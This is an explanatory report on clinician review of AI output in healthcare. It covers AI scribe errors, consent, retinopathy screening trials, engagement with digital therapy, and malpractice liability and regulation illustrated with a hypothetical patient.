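Patients can spot some mistakes in their visit notes because they remember parts of the visit better than the doctor does. Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020). Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one visit note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The survey predates the spread of AI scribes, and the 21% is a share of patients, not of notes. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and some who reported a mistake may have been wrong.

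Patients should be able to spot several of the errors in Fox's audit. A man called John Smith would notice that the note described him as a woman. Another patient would notice that the note recorded a thumb splint as fitted, when the doctor had suggested one and immediately changed his mind. Patients are less likely to notice a slightly wrong blood test value, or a plan that leaves out the diagnosis behind it.

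This check comes late, because patients normally see the note after the doctor has signed it, when another clinician may already have acted on it. As with test results, patients with more education are probably more likely to read their notes on the portal, so the check favours them. Gerke and Simon want clinics to tell patients in plain terms how to have their records corrected, without making them feel responsible for catching errors.

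American patients have a legal right to request a correction, but the clinic can refuse if it considers the record accurate. If the signed note records that Ruth told the doctor she had stopped taking ibuprofen, and she disputes this after the clinic has deleted the recording, she has only her memory of the visit to support her request.

### Labelling the source

Labels could show later readers how far to trust each statement. In Fox's audit, two of the three scribes recorded what patients said on the telephone as examination findings. During one call the clinician said an examination was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". Another note listed a patient's home temperature reading among the clinic's measurements, and gave it as 13.7°C. A later doctor will usually give more weight to a rash a colleague saw than to one a patient described.

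Labeling each statement in a note by its source would be more useful than marking the whole note "AI-assisted." Clinicians at Wisconsin now use the scribe for 64.2% of the notes where it is available, so a label on the whole note would appear on most of them and wouldn't solve this problem. Labels on individual statements could distinguish what the patient told a chatbot, what she told the doctor, what the doctor observed and what the software inferred. Ruth's record might then show that she reported heavy drinking to the clinic's chatbot on Monday and that the doctor confirmed it on Wednesday. Without these labels, her one answer to the chatbot could turn up in three later notes and look like three separate confirmations.

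Detailed labels make a note longer, and doctors already complain about long notes. A doctor might also treat "collected by AI" as a disclaimer and sign without checking. Doctors would be less likely to do this if the label also showed who had confirmed the statement, or that nobody had.

### Consent to the recording

Gerke and Simon build their commentary in the AMA Journal of Ethics around an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY doesn't want this recorded and declines the scribe software on the consent form. At the clinic, XY gives in after an assistant says that most patients consent and the doctor says he relies on the software and asks whether XY has a specific concern.

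American law only partly protects XY. Gerke and Simon think doctors probably have no duty under the usual rules of informed consent to explain a scribe's risks, because the scribe isn't a treatment. Wiretapping laws may require consent to the recording, but a signed form can satisfy them even if the patient felt pressured to sign. At Wisconsin, 99.92% of patients consented and 22 declined. Most were probably comfortable with the scribe, but the consent rate can't show how many felt as XY did.

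Gerke and Simon recommend a short video about the scribe's benefits and risks, staff who can answer questions about it, and an alternative for patients who decline the scribe. The alternative matters most for XY, whose doctor seemed to have no other way to write the note. When the doctor asks at the end of the visit whether there is anything else, XY says no. Even if the scribe recorded that answer perfectly, no one reviewing the note would know about the mushrooms.

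## Does clinician review help or hinder adherence?

Some patients may lose interest while they wait for a clinician to review the AI's advice. But people may also try harder when someone they respect will see what they do, an effect that Mohr and colleagues named supportive accountability in 2011. The evidence on waiting comes mostly from eye clinics and the evidence on accountability mostly from self-help programmes, so comparing the two does not reliably show whether review helps or hinders adherence overall.

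### A wait of three to five days in Rwanda

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy). Patients usually notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so clinics photograph the retina, and a trained grader or an AI decides whom to refer to an eye specialist. Many of those referred never go.

The RAIDERS trial tested whether waiting for a human grader makes patients less likely to follow a referral. Between March and July 2021, staff at four clinics in Rwanda screened 823 adults with diabetes, and AI marked 275 for referral. The researchers randomly divided these 275 into two groups. One group received the AI's result at the screening visit, in a report that used colours to show severity. For the other group, a human graded the photographs first, and staff passed on the advice by text message and phone three to five days later.

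*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 of 136 patients (51.5%) in the immediate group went to the specialist, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the delayed group. At those rates, a clinic would have to give about eight patients an immediate result for one more to attend. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 2.61. Odds are the number who attended divided by the number who didn't, so the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.30. An odds ratio of 1.00 would mean no effect, so the difference was only just statistically significant, and it would not have been if one fewer patient in the immediate group had attended.

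Patients had 30 days to attend from the day they heard about the referral. The group that heard later, by phone, therefore had as much time as the group that got immediate results, and some of its patients must have lost interest or found the news less pressing when it came that way. Patients who got immediate results also went sooner, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Attendance also differed by sex, with men having about twice the odds of attending that women had, a larger difference than the one between the two groups.

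RAIDERS is close to a test of an approval gate, since the software had reached its conclusion and half of the patients had to wait for a human before hearing it. But it tests the timing of the review more than its quality, because the main outcome was whether patients went to the specialist, not whether the graders had corrected the AI's mistakes. The groups also differed in more than timing, since one heard the result from a person at the clinic and the other by phone or text. The delay was much longer than Ruth's 15 hours, and Ruth has a headache every morning to remind her that she needs to see someone.

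### A wait of two to four weeks in Tanzania

A larger trial in Tanzania, covering 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, found a bigger difference, according to *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, an October 2026 announcement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Of the people who needed specialist eye care, 35.9% of those screened with AI attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those given standard screening. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days with AI and 36.9 days without it, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

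In the standard pathway, staff took the photographs back to the main eye hospital on a laptop, and a trainee eye doctor graded them two to four weeks after the screening. Much of the 36.9 days was therefore spent waiting for the result. Once patients in the standard pathway had their results, those who went may have gone roughly as promptly as the others.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), shows two reasons to be careful with the comparison. The eight weeks began at screening, so a patient who learned of their referral after four weeks had only four left to attend. Graders in Britain also decided afterwards who had needed a referral. If the AI or the trainee had missed someone's disease, that person counted as not attending, although nobody had told them to attend. Some of the gap may therefore come from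 one pathway detecting more disease than the other. Both features may help explain why attendance in the standard group was far below the rate the same programme had recorded before the trial, when 42% of referred patients attended.

As in Rwanda, the two groups differed in how patients received their results as well as when. Counselling followed the same format in both groups, but patients in the AI group had it face to face and the others had it by phone. In *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, Cleland, Makupa and colleagues (2024) explain that the face-to-face counselling was done not by a doctor but by the programme's medical photographer, who had learned to use the software in less than an hour. They argue that even a nearly perfect AI may not improve patients' health if nobody explains its result well.

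Even with AI, almost two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist hadn't seen one after eight weeks. Faster results can't help patients who can't reach an eye clinic, and Tanzania has 0.8 eye doctors per million people, compared with a global average of 31.7. Researchers cited in The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* say screening won't improve outcomes across a population unless patients can get specialist care afterwards.

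### What the pooled figures combine

Leigh and colleagues combined RAIDERS with five other studies, all from before the Tanzanian results. On average, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 3.03. The results vary so much between studies that this average is hard to use. I², roughly the share of the variation between studies that chance can't explain, was 91.9%. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

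Two of the six studies have little to do with clinician review. At a youth diabetes clinic and a primary care clinic in the United States, doctors had been referring every patient with diabetes to an eye specialist without first screening them by photograph. AI let them refer only the patients whose photographs looked abnormal and, at the primary care clinic, those whose photographs the software couldn't read. A patient told that her retina looks damaged has a stronger reason to go than one told that everyone with diabetes should have a check. In the other four studies, AI replaced or came before a human grader.

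| Study | What AI replaced | Attended with AI | Attended without | What else patients got with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (RAIDERS, randomized) | Human grading | 51.5% | 39.6% | Result in person, with a colour-coded report |
| China | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% | AI report with treatment advice |
| Thailand | Human grading | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Automatic text reminders |
| California | Human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% | Nothing documented |
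| US youth clinic (randomized) | Referral of everyone | 64% | 21.7% | Education, which the comparison group also got |
| US primary care clinic | Referral of everyone | 55.4% | 18.7% | A phone call to book the appointment |

Leigh and colleagues point out that the largest absolute gains came from the two studies that replaced blanket referral. The relative gains were largest in the three American studies, where patients were about three times as likely to attend with AI, even in the California study, where AI replaced human graders. In Rwanda, China and Thailand, patients were about 1.3 times as likely to attend. None of the six studies had a ratio near the average of 1.89, though the later Tanzanian trial did. A clinic would therefore get a better idea of its likely results from the study most like its own setting than from the average.

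In the Californian study, other things changed along with the grader. Dow and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* that AI gave results within 48 hours, while human grading took up to seven days. A two-step pathway that combined AI with human graders also took up to seven days, so adding people eliminated the time saving. But human grading was used for the first 18 months, starting in September 2019, which included most of the first year of the pandemic, when many patients avoided clinics. The figures also count only appointments at the university's own eye institute. Bhavsar, Minerd and Piri (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, note that patients also gave gaps in their knowledge as reasons for not going, which a faster result wouldn't fix by itself.

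Leigh and colleagues give two attendance figures for the Thai patients screened without AI, 70.9% in a table and 77.3% in the text. Both probably come from counts in the original study, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025), *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*. Manual screening found 175 possible referrals. Staff referred 11 of these patients immediately, and eight went. The other 164 got an appointment with a visiting eye doctor, who saw 116 and referred 11 of them for other eye conditions. Nine of those 11 went. The 70.9% matches the 124 of 175 patients who either went to their immediate referral or saw the visiting doctor, and the 77.3% matches the 17 of 22 referred patients who went.

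Adding the eight to the 116 gives 124 of 175 (70.9%), and adding them to the nine gives 17 of 22 (77.3%). In the first figure, a visit to the travelling doctor counts as a completed referral, and half of the people in the second had been referred for something other than diabetic retinopathy. The eight of 11 is the closest match to the AI group, but the sample is too small to show much. The AI group's 89.1% covers only the 129 patients whose referral a retinal specialist agreed with, and they had automatic reminders. The study gives little reason to think that AI grading itself brought more people in.

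*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also reports 1.89, but as an odds ratio that combines two outcomes. Some of the studies it included measured whether people with diabetes had their eyes screened at all, and others measured whether people with a worrying result then saw a specialist. For the second outcome alone, four studies gave an odds ratio of 4.04, with a wide interval from 1.87 to 8.71. Rahmati and colleagues also marked RAIDERS down for a drop-out rate of 60.4%. That is exactly the share of the delayed group who didn't see a specialist, which was the trial's result rather than a flaw. The RAIDERS researchers had outcome data for all 275 patients.

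In a more recent study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins and found that more at-risk patients reached eye care when AI screening was in use. They compared AI screening with referral by the primary care clinician, so the study, like the two on blanket referral, doesn't show what happens when a clinician checks the AI's decision first.

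### Being answerable to someone

The supportive accountability model tries to explain why people use a health app more when another person is involved, even if that person adds nothing to the content. According to the model, users do more if they know that someone will notice what they do and expect them to explain it. Ideally, they also see that person as legitimate and knowledgeable, and the attention as help rather than pressure (summarised in Conley, DeLorenzo and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions*).

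Requiring a clinician's approval can make patients wait without making them feel accountable to anyone. When Ruth's doctor edits the chatbot's draft at noon on Tuesday, Ruth may not know that he has read her transcript, and nobody has told her they will ask whether she cut down on ibuprofen. In RECOVER, the monitoring system for cancer patients, staff can mark a patient as reviewed on a dashboard that patients can't see. For Ruth to feel accountable, her doctor would have to tell her what he had read and when he would ask about it again.

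Most of the evidence concerns human support, which is broader than review. A supporter may read the patient's entries, and may also explain exercises, send reminders and reset a forgotten password. Conley and colleagues cite a review of 208 studies in which people engaged more with supported programmes than with self-guided ones. For internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts, large meta-analyses have found that more patients respond and recover with guidance than without it. Neither finding shows how much of the effect comes from having someone read the entries rather than from the other help.

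A trial by Bur and colleagues, which Conley's team describes, comes a little closer to answering this question. It compared several kinds of support in an online self-help programme for depression. Participants with personal guidance stuck to the programme better and improved more than those with other support, such as automated reminders or a diagnostic interview beforehand. Personal guidance may have helped because participants would have to explain to someone why they had skipped an exercise.

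Conley and colleagues' own trial gives less support to the model. They gave 123 college students with symptoms of depression free access to the meditation app Headspace. One group got only the app. A second group also attended a 90-minute group session, where researchers explained the app and encouraged them to set goals. A third group attended the session and then joined a small group of peers who were meant to hold one another accountable. Students who attended the session meditated more and said they had learned more, whether or not they had a peer group afterwards. All 123 had let the researchers see their Headspace records, so this access alone can't explain the difference. Meeting the researchers may have made the students who attended the session feel accountable, or the session may have helped them understand the app better.

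Conley and colleagues cite research in which peer coaches kept people engaged as well as licensed professionals did. A clinic that wants patients to feel that someone is paying attention could therefore use a trained health worker for much of this work, as the Tanzanian programme used its photographer. Its doctors could then focus on the decisions that need them.

Software can produce some of the same persistence. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to one of two versions of a six-week self-guided therapy programme for depression, or to a waiting list. In one version, an animated character responded to what users wrote with sympathy or advice. In the other, it gave neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". Neither version included support from a therapist.

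Users with the responsive character had 1.23 times the odds of taking part each week compared with the others (95% interval 1.09 to 1.39). If half of the others took part in a given week, about 55% of the users with the responsive character would have. Depression scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups at the end or three months later. Among people who completed at least half of the sessions, the group with the responsive character did better than the waiting list on one measure at three months. But people who persist with a programme differ from people on a waiting list in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

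So and colleagues think that sympathy kept people going. Users who received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of completing an exercise every week after that, while advice made no significant difference. The tenfold figure probably greatly overstates the messages' effect. The character responded to what people wrote, so anyone who skipped the first exercise got no sympathy, and such people were already less likely to continue. The software was also much simpler than current language models, which might hold people's attention better. Sympathetic messages from software don't make the user answerable to anyone, so at least part of what looks like accountability in other trials may just be the pleasure of getting a reply.

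None of these trials told some patients that a clinician would read their data and others that nobody would. A service that monitors blood pressure at home could run such a test fairly easily. Every patient would get the same automatic feedback, a nurse would read the weekly figures of a randomly chosen half, and patients would be told which group they were in. The researchers would need pill counts as well as the readings, because patients who know that a nurse is looking may leave out bad readings.

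### Programmes that managed without support

Human support seems to add less when the programme itself is good at keeping people involved. Saar, Brandes and Baumel (2025), in *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?*, studied an online course for parents of young children with behaviour problems. The course sent parents tips just before they collected their children, asked short daily questions and gave automatic feedback on the answers. In an earlier trial, 68.9% of parents completed all the modules of this version, compared with 27.9% of parents using a version without these features.

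Saar and colleagues then compared 38 parents who took the improved course alone with 38 similar parents who could also contact a psychologist by chat and phone. The psychologist praised their progress, commented on their daily answers and got in touch if they went quiet. This support is close to what is recommended under the accountability model, yet 76.3% of the supported parents completed every module, compared with 81.6% of those on their own. The children's behaviour improved about equally in both groups. Supported parents logged in more often, mainly to exchange messages with the psychologist.

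The groups were small, and the parents took the course at different times instead of being assigned at random. More seriously, the comparison includes only parents who completed the final questionnaire. About one in eight parents in each study had dropped out by then, and those are the people a supporter might have brought back.

Carter, Frith and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Engagement with the Online 'Parenting with Anxiety' Intervention*, found a much larger difference among 28 anxious parents in southern England, half of whom had money problems. Parents could take an online course alone or with up to three meetings with a trainee psychologist. Of the 15 without meetings, 12 never logged in, compared with four of the 13 with meetings. But most of those with meetings had met the researcher at coffee mornings, while eight of the 15 without them signed up after places with meetings had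 closed. Carter and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the support alone.

In an earlier trial of the same course with more than 1,800 parents and no therapist, only 19% finished every module, but parents' and children's anxiety still fell slightly. Adherence to a programme is therefore a poor measure of whether people get better. This is less of a problem in the eye clinics, where a patient who never sees the specialist can't get treatment.

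In several of these studies, contact at the start seems to have mattered most. One group session was enough to raise the students' use of Headspace. In Carter's study, the three parents who missed the first meeting all dropped out. In the eye trials, patients had their one conversation when they learned the result. If the pattern holds in larger trials, a clinic could get much of the benefit from one early conversation, which takes far less of clinicians' time than reading everything patients send.

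### An immediate result with a person to follow

Review before release has a clear advantage in the eye clinics because it saves patients unnecessary trips. In Thailand, the specialist agreed with only 129 of the AI's 201 referrals (64.2%). Suppose an AI with the same record refers 1,000 patients, 642 of whom need a specialist, and patients attend at the rates seen in Rwanda.

| | AI result given at once | Perfect graders check first |
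|---|---|---|
| Patients with eye disease who attend | 331 | 254 |
| Patients who attend unnecessarily | 184 | 0 |

Checking first would prevent 184 unnecessary visits, but about 76 fewer people with eye disease would see a specialist. Most patients would probably accept a wasted trip to reduce their risk of going blind. Whether to check first is less obvious where specialists are so scarce that each unnecessary visit takes an appointment from someone else. The figures come from different countries with different referral thresholds, and real graders would make mistakes, so the table only illustrates the trade-off.

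A clinic could avoid much of this choice by having graders check the photographs after the patient has heard the AI's result. *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* proposes that staff give the patient the AI's result as provisional, explain it and book the appointment before she leaves. A grader could then phone her if she didn't need to go. In Tanzania, patients who attended their appointments after AI screening did so 11 days later on average. Graders as fast as those in Rwanda, who took three to five days, could cancel many of the unnecessary visits in time, but graders who took two to four weeks would usually be too late.

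The same check could find patients whom the AI had wrongly sent home. The AI missed few cases of diabetic retinopathy in Thailand, where the specialist disagreed with five of its 444 negative results. But Cleland and colleagues warn that their software checks only for retinopathy, whereas a human grader would usually notice glaucoma, which can also cause blindness. Patients with a clear result have no appointment where a doctor might discover a mistake, so their photographs may need a human reader even more than the abnormal ones.

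Releasing the AI's advice before a clinician reviews it is easiest to defend when the advice is to see a doctor. The specialist will examine the patient before anyone treats her, so a false alarm means an unnecessary trip and some worry. Advice to stop a medicine or stay at home has no such check, and a few hours' delay for review would be a minor drawback. None of the eye studies shows that a delay that short makes patients less likely to follow through.

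On Monday night, the clinic's chatbot could tell Ruth that she needs an examination this week and offer her a time, but hold the list of possible causes for her doctor. Where the law allows only doctors to make even that recommendation, it might be enough for the clinic's doctors to agree in advance on a standing rule to offer an early appointment to anyone over 50 with a new headache. On Tuesday, the doctor would phone, mention that he had read about the ibuprofen, and ask her to write down each dose so they could go over the record together on Wednesday. He would then have to look at it, because if he never mentioned it, she would reasonably conclude that nobody reads what she writes.

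## Who is accountable when a clinician has approved the AI's output

If Ruth's doctor approves a message that is wrong and harms her, she may want compensation, an explanation, and some assurance that it won't happen to another patient. The doctor's approval helps most with compensation, because it gives her an obvious person to sue. He can tell her what he read and why he agreed with it, but probably not why the software wrote it. Only the developer can change the software, though the clinic can stop using it.

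### Negligence with an AI in the room

To win a malpractice case in either the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Courts in both countries increasingly ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, so a wrong diagnosis isn't negligent in itself. American juries usually have to choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

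Most legal experts regard AI as a tool and hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A doctor who carelessly follows wrong AI advice is in much the same position as one who misreads a test. The doctor has a good defence if a careful colleague would also have accepted the advice. A doctor who overrides correct advice can also be negligent, and this becomes more likely as the software becomes part of ordinary care.

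Ruth could also sue the clinic, both as the doctor's employer and for its own decisions, such as buying software it hadn't tested or giving doctors a minute per case. Suing the developer is harder. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that when nobody can see how software reached its output, it is hard to establish what caused an error and who is responsible. The developer can also argue that a trained professional saw the output, could have corrected it, and signed it. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

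### What mock jurors decided

Few malpractice cases reach a jury, so researchers have put invented ones to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The miss was the same each time, but the researchers varied what participants learned about the AI:

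| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

It helped the radiologist a little when the AI agreed with him and hurt him a lot when it disagreed. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right. They were more forgiving when told the AI's error rate, but a clinic can use that defence only if it knows the rate. For a chatbot that summarises interviews, someone would have to measure how often it leaves out important symptoms.

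Blame also depends on whether the clinician reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 study in which 282 people read about a similar missed bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only after the flag, nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 53% did. His error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions, so participants were presumably giving him credit for forming his own view first. Reading everything twice takes longer, but forming a view first may also help patients, since Chanda's physicians, who also answered first, often resisted the AI's wrong advice.

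Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says of the radiologist's incentive, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The endocrinologist in the BMJ's thyroid example has the same incentive.

Tacconelli and colleagues studied AI treatment advice rather than image reading. In their fictional case, a patient with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

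| Average rating | Standard dose advised, doctor followed | Standard dose advised, doctor rejected | Unusual dose advised, doctor followed | Unusual dose advised, doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the ratings differed little between doctors who followed the advice and those who didn't. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 US adults. These ratings don't support some legal scholars' prediction that doctors would face more liability for following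 unusual AI advice.

The gaps are modest, at less than one point on the scale. The researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. In all these experiments people judged a short written case, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and argues about the verdict. None of the cases involved a doctor who approved a summary without reading the conversation behind it.

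### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors failed and the pilots had to fly by hand.

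Some doctors already expect to be held responsible if they rely on AI and a patient is harmed. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and whose patient then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

The usual argument for holding the clinician accountable is that patients need a person who can answer for the decision. If a clinic told a patient that "the system" had chosen her appointment date, she would have to find out which company wrote the software and what its contract said. A doctor is named, licensed and usually insured, so she can ask him what happened, complain to the medical board or sue him. Knowing this gives the doctor a reason to read the AI's output carefully.

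This reply is convincing only if the doctor could have caught the error. If he had ten minutes and the transcript beside the draft, it is fair to hold him responsible. If the clinic expected him to approve 40 summaries an hour, Elish's description fits, and his signature mostly protects the people who set that pace. A clinic could still name a doctor as responsible for every message, but give him enough time to review it and accept the cost of errors that a careful reader would have missed. It could also negotiate for the developer to pay part of that cost.

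### Four rules that depend on review

California's AB 3030 requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and tell the patient how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024). The exemption requires a review but doesn't define one. Most of the physicians in Biro's study let through a reply that overlooked a child's ketoacidosis, and a California clinic could send that reply without a label as long as a physician had read it. An earlier version of the bill seems to have required a label on reviewed messages too, judging by an analysis from the Medical Board of California (2024). The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024) shows no amendments since enactment.

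Illinois has much stricter limits on AI in therapy. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in effect since August 1, 2025, forbids therapists to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate a treatment plan only with the therapist's "review and approval". The law doesn't define review either, but the therapist keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use", and so is still accountable after a careless approval. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the approval rule would bind Ruth's therapist but not her doctor. In Illinois, her clinic probably couldn't offer the evening chats, even if the therapist read them carefully.

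The FDA regulates the software, not the doctor's review. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than rely mainly on the software.

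FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works and how they tested it, and that the software alert the professional when information is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. The law firm Cooley calls that point controversial in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), because the FDA supports it with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. Newer medical experiments, such as the one by Jabbour and colleagues, would have better supported the claim that wrong AI output misleads clinicians.

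The FDA's approach requires software to make effective review possible, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the review happens. It also gives developers a reason to send recommendations through a doctor, because software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, while software that makes the same recommendations to a doctor may be exempt. This supports the complaint in the BMJ that approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

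The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring effective review. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can "effectively" oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

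But neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch, and the trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggested that knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. The economics researcher Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, said that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Most medical AI that Europe regulates as a device counts as high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate proposal that would remove most medical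 devices from the high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could later restore some of those requirements.

### A symptom missing from the summary

Suppose Ruth also tells the chatbot on Monday night that she saw double twice over the weekend. Double vision with a headache that is worst on waking can be a sign of raised pressure inside the skull, and a careful doctor would want to examine her urgently. The transcript contains her answer, but the AI's summary leaves it out, and the draft message offers a routine appointment in three weeks. Her doctor reads the summary and approves the message in under a minute, without opening the transcript. Ten days later Ruth has a seizure, and a scan finds a tumour.

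To win a case against the doctor, Ruth would have to show that a careful doctor would have opened the transcript. The defence would be stronger if most of the doctor's colleagues work from summaries, but a court could decide that this common practice is careless. She would also have to show that the ten-day delay harmed her. It might have made little difference to the tumour, but earlier treatment might have prevented the seizure.

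The juror experiments don't settle how a jury would decide Ruth's case. Her lawyer could show the jury her answer in the transcript, which would make it look as if the AI had found the symptom and the doctor had ignored it. The doctor's lawyer could show them the summary, in which the AI had missed it too. In the brain-bleed experiment, the share of jurors who sided against the doctor was about 25 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when it had missed it.

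Responsibility would fall differently under other designs:

| Design | Who is most exposed to a claim | Who can explain the error | Who can prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, with the transcript one click away | The doctor, and the clinic as his employer | The doctor for his approval, the developer for the summary | The developer, or the clinic by making doctors read transcripts about new headaches |
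| Approval, with only the summary available | The clinic and the developer | The developer for the summary, the clinic for hiding the transcript | The developer, or the clinic by showing doctors the transcript |
| Direct release | The clinic and the developer | The developer | The developer, or the clinic by withdrawing the software |
| Sampled review | The clinic and the developer, plus any reviewer who missed the omission | The developer for the summary, whoever set the sampling rule for the lack of review | Reviewers who notice the pattern, together with the developer |
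| Patient-selected sharing | Depends on whether Ruth or the software removed the symptom | Ruth for her own deletions, the developer for the software's | The developer, by showing the doctor that something is missing |

If the doctor never had access to the transcript, it's hard to blame him for not reading it. The software would also fit poorly with the FDA's guidance, which says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Under direct release, Ruth might notice the omission herself, as patients in the Boston study could when AMIE summarised what they had told it. But she may not know that double vision matters, and a clinic that relies on her to notice the omission is asking her to do the doctor's job.

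Under sampled review, a court would probably look closely at the sampling rule. Ruth could argue that a careful company would have flagged every new headache in a patient over 50. If she had deleted the mention of double vision before sending the summary, a court might reduce her compensation or reject her claim, so it would be important to establish whether she or the software deleted it.

In every design, the same error can recur unless someone tells the developer. If Ruth's doctor opened every transcript from now on, he would protect his own patients, but the software would go on dropping symptoms at other clinics. Once Article 26 applies, a clinic that identified a serious incident would have to inform the developer and the authorities immediately. If the clinic had reason to think that normal use of the software posed a risk, it would also have to suspend that use.

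### What the logs must show

To sort out Ruth's case, an investigator would need records of:

- the full transcript, with the time of each answer
- the summary and draft message exactly as the software produced them, and the version of the software
- anything Ruth deleted before sending
- which pages the doctor opened, for how long, and what he changed
- who could have stopped the message, and what the clinic did once someone noticed the error

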